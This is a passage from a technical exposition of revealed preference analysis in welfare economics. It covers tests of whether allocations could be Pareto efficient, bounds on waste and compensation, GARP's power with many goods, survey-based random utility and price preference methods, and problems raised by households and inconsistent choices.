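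Bachmann did find restrictions when he also required individual rationality, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than they started. For example, if someone starts with (3, 1) and ends with (1, 3), she must like (1, 3) at least as much as (3, 1). If she later starts with (2, 4) and ends with (3, 1), she must like (3, 1) at least as much as (2, 4). Together, these imply that she likes (1, 3) at least as much as (2, 4), which is impossible if she prefers having more of both goods.

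The same difficulty arises with goods that can't be divided. In *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025), people start with one house each and end with another, and any reallocation can be rationalised by supposing that everyone ends up with their favourite house. To get a meaningful test, the article assumes that people of the same type have the same preferences.

Purchases at known prices also give information about preferences. Person A's purchases rule out the utility function "food plus fuel", because she bought (6, 1) when she could have bought (8, 0). Chambers and Echenique assume that the planner has records like hers for a whole group, and ask whether another allocation, which the group may never have chosen, could be efficient.

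### Empirical domination

An allocation x *empirically dominates* y if it uses no more of any good in total, $x_i$ bests $y_i$ for every person $i$, and $x_i$ strictly bests $y_i$ for at least one of them. This is the definition of Pareto domination with besting in place of the unknown utilities. Chambers and Echenique's main result, Theorem 3, is that if a group data set can be rationalised, the following are equivalent:

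1. The allocation y is Pareto efficient for some profile of monotone, explicitly quasiconcave utility functions that fits the data.
2. The allocation y is Pareto efficient for some profile of monotone, concave utility functions that fits the data.
3. No allocation empirically dominates y.

If these statements hold, y is *possibly efficient*.

For example, suppose a rationing scheme gives person A (4, 0) and person B (4, 5). A's record contains purchases of (6, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 6) at prices (2, 1). B's only recorded purchase is (4.5, 1.5) at prices (10, 1). He spent 46.5 when (4, 5) would have cost 45, so he strictly prefers the bundle he bought to his ration.

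Since A's purchase of (1, 6) is weakly revealed preferred to (4, 0), any supporting price $q$ of her ration must satisfy $4q_1 \le q_1 + 6q_2$, which simplifies to

$$q_1 \le 2q_2.$$

Her purchase of (6, 1) adds nothing, because it costs more than (4, 0) at any prices. For B's ration, a supporting price must satisfy $4q_1 + 5q_2 < 4.5q_1 + 1.5q_2$, or

$$q_1 > 7q_2.$$

A would buy her ration only if a unit of food cost no more than 2 units of fuel, and B would buy his only if it cost more than 7, so there are no prices at which both would buy their rations.

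They can therefore gain by trading. If A gives B half a unit of food for 3.5 units of fuel, A has (3.5, 3.5) and B has (4.5, 1.5). The total is still (8, 5). A's new bundle is halfway between her two purchases and is strictly better than (4, 0). B's new bundle is one he once chose when (4, 5) was cheaper. The new allocation empirically dominates the rations.

The test is useful for allocations such as rations. If everybody had instead bought their share of y at the same market prices, those prices would support all the shares, so y would automatically be possibly efficient.

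### From prices to a better allocation

Every concave function is explicitly quasiconcave, so the second statement in the theorem implies the first. The first implies the third because an allocation that empirically dominates y makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off under every fitting profile of this kind. The hard part is showing that if no allocation empirically dominates y, some fitting profile makes y efficient.

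Chambers and Echenique look for a single price vector $q$ that supports everyone's share of y. If one exists, Afriat's theorem provides concave utility functions under which each $y_i$ is a best affordable choice at $q$. Any allocation that Pareto dominated y would cost more in total at these prices, so it would have to use more of at least one good than y does.

To find $q$, they treat $y_i$ as an imaginary purchase by person $i$. If $U_i$ is its utility and $\lambda_i$ the corresponding marginal utility of income, each real purchase $x_i^k$ must satisfy

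$$U_i^k \le U_i + \lambda_i\, q \cdot (x_i^k - y_i).$$

Both $\lambda_i$ and $q$ are unknown, so we seem to have the same problem as Brown and Matzkin. But we can choose the units of each person's utility. If we divide all of person $i$'s utilities and marginal utilities by $\lambda_i$, her inequalities remain true and the new $\lambda_i$ is 1. Doing this separately for everybody turns the condition into

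$$U_i^k \le U_i + q \cdot (x_i^k - y_i),$$

which is linear. The bundles in the inequalities for real purchases are all known, so those inequalities are linear as well.

If this system has no solution, linear programming duality provides multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. For A and B, it is easiest to start from the conditions on prices:

$$
\begin{aligned}
2q_1 + q_2 &> 0 && \text{from A's purchase of } (6,1),\\
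-3q_1 + 6q_2 &\ge 0 && \text{from A's purchase of } (1,6),\\
0.5q_1 - 3.5q_2 &> 0 && \text{from B's purchase of } (4.5,1.5).
\end{aligned}
$$

Half of the first line plus half of the second gives $-0.5q_1 + 3.5q_2 > 0$, and adding the third gives $0 > 0$. We can use the multipliers to construct a better allocation, in which A gets half of (6, 1) plus half of (1, 6), or (3.5, 3.5), and B gets all of (4.5, 1.5).

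The same construction works for any group. Only purchases that are revealed preferred to a person's share of y need positive multipliers. Chambers and Echenique prove this by splitting the multipliers into closed loops, each running from $y_i$ up a chain of revealed preference and back. They then scale the multipliers so that each person's add up to at most 1. If a person's multipliers add up to 0.4, her new bundle is 40% purchases and 60% the bundle she already had. The new bundles add up to no more than the old total, because otherwise the combined inequalities would not contradict each other.

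In practice, the planner can work with the conditions on prices alone. For a thousand people with thirty purchases each, in nine categories of goods, she needs to find nine prices, non-negative and not all zero, that satisfy at most 30,000 inequalities, which is an easy problem for a computer.

### One alternative for every profile

Suppose the planner has found that y is inefficient under every profile that fits the data. Then for each of these profiles, some allocation Pareto dominates y. But that allocation might differ between profiles, and since the planner doesn't know the true profile, she wouldn't know which one to choose.

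Theorem 3 rules this out. If y is inefficient under every fitting profile, some allocation empirically dominates it, and that same allocation is an improvement under all the profiles. The planner can recommend that allocation without learning more about people's preferences.

Knowing that an option isn't the best doesn't by itself imply that any particular alternative is certain to be better. *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) shows this with an example about lotteries. A planner knows that someone prefers one of two policies, but not which one. Tossing a coin to choose between them is never best, because the preferred policy would be better. Yet no alternative is certain to be better than the coin toss, since any lottery that favours one policy may favour the wrong one.

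Carroll proved a result parallel to Theorem 3 for lotteries over finitely many policies. One of his conditions is that an average of any two plausible utility functions is also plausible. The coin example violates this condition, because an average of a function that ranks one policy higher and a function that ranks the other higher can rank them equally. Concave functions that fit a purchase record satisfy it, because if two functions are both highest at the bundle someone bought, among those she could afford, so is their average.

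Carroll also showed that his result can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose someone's utility from an amount $t$ between 0 and 1 is $at - bt^2$, and the planner knows only that $a$ and $b$ are positive. Zero is never the best amount, because a small enough positive amount is always better. But any particular positive amount is worse than zero if $b$ is large enough relative to $a$, so no single alternative is certain to be an improvement.

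Consumers also choose among infinitely many bundles, but Theorem 3 avoids this problem. A finite record gives finitely many linear inequalities, so the duality argument works. In *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known*, Carlier and Dana (2013) found more general conditions for exchange economies in which the planner knows only that each person's utility function belongs to some family of concave functions.

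The theorem also depends on convex preferences. Suppose A has the non-convex utility function from the previous section, under which she concentrates on one good and values (4, 0) at 4 and (3.5, 3.5) at 3.5. Suppose B's utility is the smaller of $10z_1 + z_2 - 46.5$ and $100z_2 - 150$, which fits his purchase and gives his ration a value of −1.5. A needs at least 4 units of food or 4 units of fuel to be as well off as with her ration. If she keeps 4 units of food, B has at most (4, 5), so he can't gain, and A can't gain without making him worse off. If she takes 4 units of fuel, B has at most 1 unit of fuel and his utility is −50 or less. The rations are therefore efficient for these two people, even though their purchases would prove the rations inefficient if preferences were convex.

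### What passing the test means

The new allocation, (3.5, 3.5) for A and (4.5, 1.5) for B, passes the test. Any prices support A's bundle, because neither of her purchases is revealed preferred to it. Any prices also support B's bundle, because he has already bought it once and buying it again is consistent with that purchase. The same prices, such as (1, 1), can therefore support both bundles, so the allocation is possibly efficient.

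The allocation may still be inefficient. Suppose A's utility is the smaller of $z_1 + 2z_2 - 4$ and $2z_1 + z_2 - 8$, and B's is $10z_1 + z_2$. Both functions fit the records. If A gives B another half unit of food in exchange for 1.5 units of fuel, A has (3, 5) and B has (5, 0). A's utility rises from 2.5 to 3 and B's from 46.5 to 50. But the planner can't recommend this second trade, because it makes someone worse off under other functions that fit the records. For example, if B's utility is the smaller of $10z_1 + z_2 - 46.5$ and $z_1 + z_2 - 6$, the trade lowers it from 0 to −1.

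A and B could reach the first new allocation without a planner. At prices (7, 1), A's ration and (3.5, 3.5) are both worth 28, and B's ration and (4.5, 1.5) are both worth 33. Since any prices support the new bundles, some fitting profile makes this trade a market equilibrium. The 2022 version of Chambers and Echenique's article has a general condition for when people could reach an allocation by trading what they already have. This condition is stricter than possible efficiency, which also allows the government to use taxes and subsidies.

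Chambers and Echenique sketch a similar method for testing fairness, which checks whether an allocation could be free of envy, so that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. The planner adds an imaginary purchase of every bundle in the allocation to each person's record. In the example, B can't envy A, because A's new bundle would have cost him 38.5 when he spent 46.5 on his own. A may or may not envy B.

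### How much is wasted

In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) proposed a way to measure inefficiency. His coefficient $\rho$ is the smallest fraction of the available goods that could keep everyone as well off as they are now. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the economy could throw away a tenth of every good without making anyone worse off.

The coefficient depends on utilities, so purchase records can only put bounds on it. Chambers and Echenique derive these bounds for an allocation that people actually bought. The upper bound requires a person's new bundle to be at least as good as her old one under every utility function of Afriat's kind that fits her purchases, while the lower bound requires this under only one such function. The lower bound then holds for all concave monotone utility functions that fit, and the upper bound for all of Afriat's functions.

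The same idea applies to the rations. Suppose B gets (4.5, 1.5) and A gets a mixture of about 52% of (4, 0) and 48% of (1, 6), which is roughly (2.55, 2.90). Neither person is worse off than before under any concave utility function that fits their choices. Together the new bundles use about 7.05 units of food and 4.40 of fuel, or 88% of each total. The rations therefore waste at least 12% of the goods.

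The waste can't exceed 50%. With less than half of the goods, there would be less than 4 units of food and 2.5 of fuel, so even if B received everything, he would have less of both than his ration of (4, 5) and be worse off. For some utilities that fit the observed choices, half is enough to leave nobody worse off. Suppose A's utility is the smallest of $z_1 + 2z_2 - 4$, $2z_1 + z_2 - 8$ and $12z_2 - 8$, and B's is the smaller of $10z_1 + z_2 - 46.5$ and $20z_1 - 90$. A's 4 units of food are then worthless to her without fuel, and B's 5 units of fuel are worthless to him without more food. Giving B (4, 0) and A nothing leaves both as well off as before.

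### Compensation with unknown preferences

Chambers and Echenique also apply their method to one of the old compensation tests, weak Kaldor dominance, which requires that no redistribution of the goods in y Pareto dominates x. Let $X$ and $Y$ again be the total quantities in the two allocations. Corollary 4 is that some fitting profile of concave monotone utilities gives x this property if there is *no* allocation z and number $\kappa \ge 0$ such that $z_i$ bests $x_i$ for everyone, strictly bests it for at least one person, and

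$$\sum_i z_i \le X + \kappa\,(Y - X).$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the condition is that x is possibly efficient. With $\kappa = 1$, it is that no division of $Y$ empirically dominates x. The other values of $\kappa$ come from the proof, which is a search for prices $q$ that support everyone's share of x and also satisfy $q \cdot Y \le q \cdot X$. The number $\kappa$ is the multiplier on this last inequality, which is almost the national income comparison that Hicks proposed in 1940. The difference is that Hicks used observed prices, while the planner here may use any prices that the records allow.

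If the condition holds, the planner can't be sure that moving from x to y would produce enough gains to compensate the losers. It often holds when people have made few purchases. For example, suppose a reform would change the total of A and B's new allocation from (8, 5) to (20, 4). At prices (1, 20), the total is worth 108 before the reform and 100 after it. These prices support both people's bundles, so for some fitting profile, 12 more units of food can't make up for one less unit of fuel.

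The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the planner learns less when it fails. Suppose the group's only member is the shopper who bought (1, 2) and (0, 4) at prices (2, 1), and she has (0.5, 3) in x and (5, 0) in y. Only prices proportional to (2, 1) support (0.5, 3). At prices (2, 1), y costs 10 and x costs 4, so the condition fails. But her utility could be the smaller of $2z_1 + z_2$ and $10z_2 - 16$, which fits her purchases. This function gives x a value of 4 and y a value of −16, so she wouldn't need to be paid to stay at x. Moving a tenth of the way from x to y would make her better off, but moving all the way would make her much worse off. A test based on a straight budget line can't distinguish the small move from the full one.

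### Several allocations at once

Chambers and Echenique's Example 1 shows that testing each year separately isn't enough for a planner to determine whether a group's allocations in several years could all have been efficient.

Suppose Eli has no recorded purchases. Fay bought (1, 2) and (0, 4) at prices (2, 1), and (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2). The two allocations are:

| Allocation | Eli's bundle | Fay's bundle | Total |
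|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (4, 1) |

Each allocation is possibly efficient, because any prices support Eli's bundle and some prices support Fay's.

But Fay's purchases at prices (2, 1) imply that she strictly prefers (1, 3) to (0, 4). If Eli liked (0, 1) at least as much as (1, 0), he could give Fay his unit of food for one of her units of fuel, and the first allocation would be inefficient. So the first allocation can be efficient only if Eli strictly prefers a unit of food to a unit of fuel. By the same argument with the goods reversed, the second allocation can be efficient only if he strictly prefers a unit of fuel to a unit of food. He can't have both preferences, so no single utility function for Eli makes both allocations efficient.

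The linear method doesn't work here because it relies on choosing the units of each person's utility so that $\lambda_i = 1$. With two allocations, each person has two imaginary purchases, at two different unknown price vectors. We can set one of her marginal utilities of income to 1, but the other remains unknown and multiplies an unknown price vector, so the system is polynomial again. We can still test the allocations separately, and if one fails, they can't all be efficient. If they all pass, we still don't know whether they can all be efficient together.

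One way to restore linearity is to assume quasilinear utility, which equals the utility of the goods plus the amount of money left over. An extra unit of money then always adds one unit of utility, so every $\lambda$ is 1 and no unknowns are multiplied together. Chambers and Echenique show that a linear test can then determine whether any finite number of allocations could all be efficient for the same people.

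Quasilinear utility is a much stronger assumption than GARP. Suppose someone buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 1), and later, with a higher income, buys (3, 3) at prices (2, 2). Her purchases satisfy GARP, because she couldn't have afforded (3, 3) the first time. But if her utility is quasilinear, the extra goods were worth the same amount to her both times. That amount would have to be at most 2, because she didn't pay 2 more for them the first time, and at least 4, because she paid 4 more for them the second time. Quasilinear utility can't explain why people buy more when they become richer, so it suits goods that take up a small part of the budget better than it suits a household's total spending.

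## What spending data can decide, 2003 to 2026

A purchase is evidence about how someone ranks two bundles only if she could have afforded both, and many records contain few useful cases of this. If her budget grows so much between two purchases that she can now afford anything she could have bought before, her second purchase is revealed preferred to her first, whatever she bought. This is roughly what happened with Varian's American totals, and such a ranking shows little about her tastes. Her choices are more informative if the two budgets cross, meaning that each includes some bundles the other does not.

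### Many goods, few rankings

Person A had 8 to spend at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1). Suppose a shopper with the same two budgets divides her money at random, with every division equally likely. She can afford her first purchase again on the second occasion if she first spent at least two thirds of her money on fuel, which has since become cheaper. The chance of this is one in three. By symmetry, the chance that she could have afforded her second purchase on the first occasion is also one in three.

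Now suppose there are twenty goods. Ten halve in price between the two occasions and ten double, and she again has the same amount to spend both times. As before, she must have spent at least two thirds of her money on the goods that became cheaper. But a random division among twenty goods usually puts about half the money on any ten of them, so the chance of reaching two thirds is only 6.5%.

| Number of goods | Neither purchase revealed preferred | One revealed preferred to the other | Each revealed preferred to the other |
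|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 20 | 87% | 12% | 0.4% |

With twenty goods, revealed preference usually does not rank the purchases against each other, even though the budgets cross. The last column shows how often the shopper, who has no preferences, violates GARP. She passes the test more than 99% of the time.

Crawford and Tian prove a general version of the result about GARP. Hold the number of purchases $T$ fixed and let the number of goods $K$ grow. The fraction of all possible choices that satisfy GARP is then at least

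$$1 - C_T\, e^{-cK},$$

where $C_T$ is the number of cycles that $T$ purchases could form and $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the prices. The theorem has two assumptions. No price, measured relative to the shopper's budget, may change by an arbitrarily large factor between two purchases, and the differences between goods in how their prices change must not fade away as $K$ grows.

The proof uses the average ratio of new to old prices across goods. In the example, half the prices double and the other half fall by 50%, so this average is 1.25 in both directions. Crawford and Tian show that every cycle contains at least one step where the average is above 1. That step requires the shopper to have concentrated her spending on goods with low ratios, and when there are many goods, very few of the possible ways to divide a budget are that lopsided.

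The theorem applies only to contradictions and doesn't imply that every ranking becomes rare. If the shopper had 16 to spend on the second occasion, the average ratio relative to her budget would be 0.625, and she could afford her first purchase whatever it was. So when there are many goods, the ranking of two random purchases depends mostly on the budgets and hardly at all on the choices.

To find out how many goods are too many for the test, Crawford and Tian simulated random purchases, using price variation from scanner records of nearly a million grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area between 1993 and 1995. With ten random purchases, more than 90% of records satisfy GARP once there are nine goods. Adding purchases makes random records only slightly less likely to pass, since even with fifty purchases the pass rate reaches 95% at twenty goods. Reducing price variation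 has a larger effect, because similar budgets cross more often. With 25 purchases, 90% of random records pass at 14 goods, but when the spread of prices is halved, it takes 42 goods to reach the same pass rate.

Real shoppers don't divide their money at random, and most spend a lot on a few things, so their choices may reveal more than those of the simulated shoppers. But the simulations are a good reason not to be impressed when a detailed grocery record satisfies GARP.

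One remedy is to put goods into groups and assume weak separability, which means that a person's ranking of bundles within a group doesn't depend on what else she buys. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random records satisfy GARP. At most 73% also satisfy it within each of three groups of eight goods, and at most 7% do so within each of six groups of four. This extra power comes from the assumption, which may be false. For example, someone who has just bought a barbecue probably ranks bundles of sausages and salad differently from before.

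### Moving the budgets

Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford developed a method for dealing with badly placed budgets in articles published in 2003 and 2008. They used the British Family Expenditure Survey, which interviewed about 7,000 households a year. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018), which reused the files from the 2008 article, reports that the analysis covered three broad goods (food, services and nondurables) and households with cars and children, about a quarter of the sample.

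Households surveyed in the same year face much the same prices but have different amounts to spend. Comparing them gives an estimate of the Engel curve, which shows how purchases change with total spending when prices stay the same. An economist who has the curve for each year can estimate what a household would have bought at that year's prices with a larger or smaller budget. She can then choose the most informative budget instead of relying on the budgets people actually had.

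Ana's cost of living shows how much this can help. She bought (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2), and her record showed that at prices (3, 1) she would need between 4 and 13 units of money to be as well off as with (4, 2). Suppose we also know she always spends 60% of her budget on food at prices (2, 1), as she did when she bought (3, 4). With a budget of 7.27, she would then have bought about (2.18, 2.91). This bundle costs 8 at prices (1, 2), the same amount she spent on (4, 2). So (4, 2) is at least as good as (2.18, 2.91), which is better than anything that costs less than 7.27 at prices (2, 1).

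Any bundle that costs less than 7.27 at the new prices would also have cost less than 7.27 at prices (2, 1), because only food has become more expensive. All of these bundles are therefore worse than (4, 2), and the lower bound rises from 4 to 7.27. This is close to the true figure of 8 under the utility function used earlier. The upper bound stays at 13. The bundle (3, 4) was already the best one for setting it, because (4, 2) cost exactly as much when Ana bought (3, 4).

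Blundell, Browning and Crawford apply this idea to a sequence of years. As Crawford and Tian describe the procedure, each new budget is just enough to buy the previous bundle at the new prices. The new bundle is then revealed at least as good as the previous one, and no smaller budget would guarantee this. The procedure works best when relative prices don't change too much. An extreme price change can push the next budget so far out or in that it hardly crosses the others. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods and twenty purchases, 97% of random records with budgets set this way satisfy GARP, compared with 77% when the budgets are placed at random.

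The method has a drawback for a planner who cares about everyone. Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, describe it as loosely a revealed preference analysis of a representative consumer, and in practice of average demand. Two households with the same income may have opposite tastes, but the Engel curve averages over both. A ranking for the average household could therefore be wrong for many actual households.

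### Surveys that see each household once

The British survey interviews different households every year, so it records no more than one purchase per household. Kitamura and Stoye show that the shares of households making different kinds of choices still give some information about whether choices are consistent and who is better off.

Suppose at first that every household spends the same amount, and that we have surveys from two years whose budgets cross. In the first year, 40% of households buy a bundle they could also have afforded in the second. In the second year, 50% buy a bundle they could have afforded in the first. A household that did both would violate GARP, but the two groups needn't overlap, because 40% and 50% add up to less than 100%. If the shares were 60% and 50%, at least 10% of households would have to violate GARP, although we couldn't tell which ones.

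This assumes that the mix of preferences in the population is the same in both years, but households may differ from each other in any way.

In general, the budget lines (or planes, with more than two goods) cut each other into patches. All bundles on the same patch have the same revealed preference relations, so the only thing that matters about a household is which patch it chooses each year. There are finitely many combinations of patches that satisfy GARP. Kitamura and Stoye make each of them a column of a matrix $A$, and write the observed share of households on each patch as a vector $\pi$. The surveys are consistent with a population of utility maximisers if and only if there are non-negative population shares $\nu$ with

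$$A\nu = \pi.$$

In the example, three combinations of patches satisfy GARP. In the solution, 50% of households are revealed to prefer their first-year purchases, 40% are revealed to prefer their second-year purchases, and the purchases of the other 10% are unranked. The table shows how these groups add up to the observed shares.

| Patch | Prefer first purchase | Prefer second purchase | Unranked | Observed share |
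|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year purchase, too expensive in the second year | 50% | – | 10% | 60% |
| First-year purchase, affordable in the second year | – | 40% | – | 40% |
| Second-year purchase, affordable in the first year | 50% | – | – | 50% |
| Second-year purchase, too expensive in the first year | – | 40% | 10% | 50% |

This example has only one solution. With more years there are usually many, and linear programming can find the smallest and largest share of households with a given ranking.

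Households don't all spend the same amount, and how much they spend depends on prices and their tastes. Kitamura and Stoye therefore had to estimate how each year's households would have divided a common budget, which required further assumptions. They applied the test to the British survey with up to five goods. No mix of consistent households matched the estimated shares exactly, but the mismatch was small enough to be sampling error.

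### Preferring one set of prices to another

Deb and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal spending by ranking prices instead of bundles. New prices are revealed better than old ones if the bundle a consumer bought at the old prices would cost no more at the new ones, and strictly better if it would cost less. She could buy the same things as before and spend any money left over on something else.

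In one example, a shopper buys 6 units of petrol and 3 of food when each costs 2 per unit, and later buys 5 of petrol and 4 of food when petrol costs 3 and food costs 1. Her second purchase cost 19 and would have cost 18 at the first prices, so she is better off with the first prices, even though food was more expensive then.

Rankings of prices can also contradict each other. Suppose someone buys (4, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 1) at prices (1, 2). The first purchase would have cost 4 instead of 8 at the second prices, and the second would have cost 1 instead of 2 at the first prices, so each set of prices is revealed strictly better than the other. Deb and colleagues' generalised axiom of price preference (GAPP) forbids this contradiction and any longer cycle that includes a strict preference.

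Neither GAPP nor GARP implies the other. The purchases in the last example violate GAPP, but they satisfy GARP because (4, 0) was not affordable when she bought (0, 1). Now suppose someone buys (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 2) at prices (1, 4). She violates GARP, because each time the other bundle was cheaper than the one she bought. But she satisfies GAPP, because her first purchase would have cost more at the second prices.

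The reason for the difference is that GARP takes the amount spent as given, while GAPP treats it as part of the choice. Deb and colleagues prove that a record satisfies GAPP if and only if it fits a utility function $U(x, -e)$ that depends on the bundle $x$ and falls with the money spent, $e$. The proof adds "money left over" as an extra good with a price of 1. If the shopper starts with some large sum $M$ each time, the purchase $(p', x')$ leaves her with $M - p' \cdot x'$. At prices $p$ she could have afforded both $x'$ and that much leftover money if

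$$p \cdot x' + (M - p' \cdot x') \le M, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \cdot x' \le p' \cdot x'.$$

This is exactly the condition for $p$ to be revealed better than $p'$. So the original record satisfies GAPP if and only if the extended one satisfies GARP, which by Afriat's theorem means that some increasing utility function rationalizes the extended record.

Price preference ranks prices, not bundles of goods. Suppose the prices of two goods both fall from 2 to 1, and someone who used to buy (2, 2) now buys (1, 1). She is better off with the lower prices, because she could have kept buying (2, 2) and saved 4. But (2, 2) is still the better bundle of these two goods, and she buys less only because she would rather spend the money on something else. Price preference is therefore suited to judging a sales tax or a subsidy, but it can't show whether a ration of (1, 1) is worse than a ration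 of (2, 2). It also assumes that the person's wealth and the prices of everything else stay the same, or that the economist can adjust for the changes.

GAPP has a practical advantage for survey data. Doubling a bundle doubles its cost at both sets of prices, so it doesn't change which prices are better. Deb and colleagues can therefore divide each household's bundle by the amount it spent, which gives every household a budget of 1. They can then apply Kitamura and Stoye's method without estimating what people would have bought with a different budget.

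### How many households gained

Deb and colleagues applied the method to the British survey and to Canadian household spending data, using six years at a time. The British figures below are based on three broad goods or a finer division of them, and the Canadian figures on five categories, from food to recreation. The table shows the estimated share of households revealed better off at each year's prices, with confidence intervals in brackets. An estimate is a range when several mixes of households fit the data equally well.

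| Comparison | Better off at the later prices | Better off at the earlier prices |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1976 and 1977 | 80.3% (78.4–83.1) | 15.0–15.5% (13.0–18.3) |
| UK, 1979 and 1980 | 46.3% (43.6–49.7) | 51.7–53.0% (48.7–56.0) |
| British Columbia, 1998 and 2001 | 90.1% (87.5–92.7) | 9.9% (7.3–12.5) |
| British Columbia, 1999 and 2002 | 62.4–70.1% (59.4–72.8) | 29.9–34.1% (27.2–38.5) |

These ranges are narrow for a method that assumes so little about preferences. In the first row, between 80.3% and 85.0% of households were better off at 1977 prices. The upper bound is 85.0% because at least 15.0% were better off at 1976 prices. The gap between the bounds is the share of households whose purchases don't rank the two sets of prices.

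The lower end is the smallest share of households better off under any mix of preferences that fits the data. It has to be 100% to prove that *everyone* is better off at one set of prices, and so worse off at the other. None of the comparisons in the table comes close, and they all show that the claim is false, because in every row some households are revealed better off at each set of prices. Even in British Columbia between 1998 and 2001, where nine in ten households were better off at the later prices, the confidence interval for the share who were worse off is well above zero.

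We should expect this whenever some prices rise and others fall. A household that spends most of its money on the goods that became more expensive will lose, and a large survey will usually include such a household. If every price falls, we know without a survey that everyone gains.

Sampling makes it even harder to prove a claim about everyone, because the proof requires data on every household. Suppose all of the roughly 1,750 households in one year of the British sample were revealed better off. By a standard rule of thumb, we could be 95% confident that at most 3 in 1,750 households in the population, or about 0.17%, were exceptions. In a country of 20 million households, that still allows for about 34,000 exceptions.

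Records of the same households over time at least allow such a claim about the households in the data. Deb and colleagues also studied 2,488 Mexican households that lived in villages covered by the cash transfer programme Progresa but weren't eligible for the money at the time. The data cover up to five rounds of the households' purchases of rice, beans and sugar, including sellers' quantity discounts. GAPP was satisfied by 83% of the households. Of these, 91.3% were revealed better off at March 1999 prices than at October 1998 prices, and 3.5% were revealed worse off.

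The 2003 prices were better than the October 1998 prices for every consistent household in that comparison. This result excludes households that violated GAPP and covers only three foods. By March 1999, the median household could have given up at least 3.27 units of money and still been as well off as in October 1998, when median spending on the three foods was 27.48. A likely explanation is that the transfers led sellers to offer bigger discounts on large quantities, which helped the better-off households that bought more.

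### If preferences aren't transitive

All of these methods use chains of purchases to rank bundles. This requires transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers x to w and w to y also prefers x to y. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, drops this requirement and allows preferences to form cycles. Instead of a utility function, each person has a function $r(x, y)$ that compares two bundles, and weakly prefers x to y if $r(x, y) \ge 0$.

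The test then only has to check purchases in pairs. The buyer who took A when B was cheaper, B when C was cheaper and C when A was cheaper would pass, because no two purchases contradict each other. Youmbi otherwise proceeds as Kitamura and Stoye do, listing every combination of patches that passes the weaker test and looking for a mix that matches the observed shares.

Youmbi found that the British survey data contradict the model with transitive preferences and support the more general one. Kitamura and Stoye found no statistically significant contradiction in data from the same survey, so the evidence against transitivity is mixed.

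A planner who accepted Youmbi's model would have to give up every ranking that needs a chain. Ana's purchases would still show that she prefers (3, 4) to (2, 5), because she bought the first when she could have bought the second. They would no longer show that she prefers (3, 4) to (5, 1), because that ranking went through (4, 2). The loss may be small in practice. Youmbi cites two earlier studies, one by Sam Cosaert and Thomas Demuynck and one by Blundell and colleagues, which found that using chains improved revealed preference bounds only marginally.

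The greater problem is that if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the planner can't say which of the three leaves her best off.

### Households aren't people

The surveys record what households buy, but usually not who in the household gets what. Every household in the British sample had children, so the British estimates don't cover people living alone.

Suppose a couple used to consume (6, 6) and each partner had (3, 3). Now the household has (8, 8), but one partner gets (6, 6) and the other gets (2, 2). Every monotone utility function for the household ranks (8, 8) higher, but the second partner has a third less of each good. If all households were like this, a planner could correctly find that every household is better off, even though half the population is worse off.

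The problem also affects tests of consistency. Cara and Dev each chose consistently, but their combined purchases were inconsistent because income had shifted between them. If they are a couple, their household violates GARP, and the change in who controls the money looks like a change in preferences.

The old argument about national income also applies to households. If each partner would choose their current share at market prices, a household total worth less at those prices must leave at least one partner worse off, but not necessarily both.

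Price changes are similar. If the household's old bundle becomes cheaper, the partners can each keep what they had and share the money they save, so nobody has to lose. But someone can still lose if they don't share it. A household revealed better off has passed something like a compensation test, which doesn't guarantee that the compensation takes place.

To draw conclusions about individuals, an economist needs more evidence or more assumptions. Some goods, such as men's and women's clothing, identify their user, but food and heating don't. Another approach is to study the purchases of people who live alone and assume that they keep the same preferences when they move in with a partner. The planner would then have a record of each partner's preferences, but she would still have to find out how the couple divides its goods.

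The assumption is not obviously true. Two people can heat a room for the price of one, so living together lowers the effective price of warmth for each of them, and a person may buy less fuel without caring any less about being warm. People may also come to enjoy things because their partner does. If moving in together changes what someone wants, what she bought before is poor evidence about whether she is better off now.

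## When choices are inconsistent or do not track welfare, 2009 to 2026

Even someone who lives alone and whose tastes never change may make inconsistent choices or buy things that leave her worse off. The proof that an allocation is worse for everyone assumes that neither happens. It starts from the utility functions that fit each person's purchases, so at least one must exist for each person. It also assumes that a bundle with higher utility is better for the person who gets it.

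### One inconsistent shopper

In the inconsistent version of Ana's record, she spent 10 on (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), when (2, 5) cost 9. At prices (1, 2), she spent 12 on (2, 5), when (3, 4) cost 11. These choices violate GARP, so no monotone utility function fits them. The statement "every utility function that fits ranks x above y" is then true for any x and y, because no function fits and so none can be an exception. The planner could use it to conclude that (0, 0) is better for Ana than (100, 100), and also the reverse.

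A profile needs a utility function that fits each member's choices, so if even one member's choices are inconsistent, no profile fits the group's data. Any claim about all fitting profiles is then trivially true, including the claim that a famine would be better for everyone. Chambers and Echenique avoid this by assuming that the group data set can be rationalised, which is a strong assumption for a large group. If 1% of people are inconsistent, a random group of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The planner could leave these people out, but then her conclusion would no longer apply to everyone.

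### Allowing for small mistakes

Ana's mistake is small. She could have saved 1 out of 10 on the first day or 1 out of 12 on the second. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argues that nobody should expect consumers to maximise utility exactly, and that economists should ask how far they fall short in money. He uses a measure that Afriat had proposed. Choose a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and count a purchase $x^k$ as revealed preferred to $z$ only if

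$$p^k \cdot z \le e\,(p^k \cdot x^k).$$

If $e$ is 0.9, we conclude that the shopper likes a bundle no better than the one they bought only if it costs at least 10% less. Lowering $e$ removes links, and at $e = 0$ almost none remain to contradict each other. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest $e$ that removes all the contradictions (strictly, the limit of the values that do).

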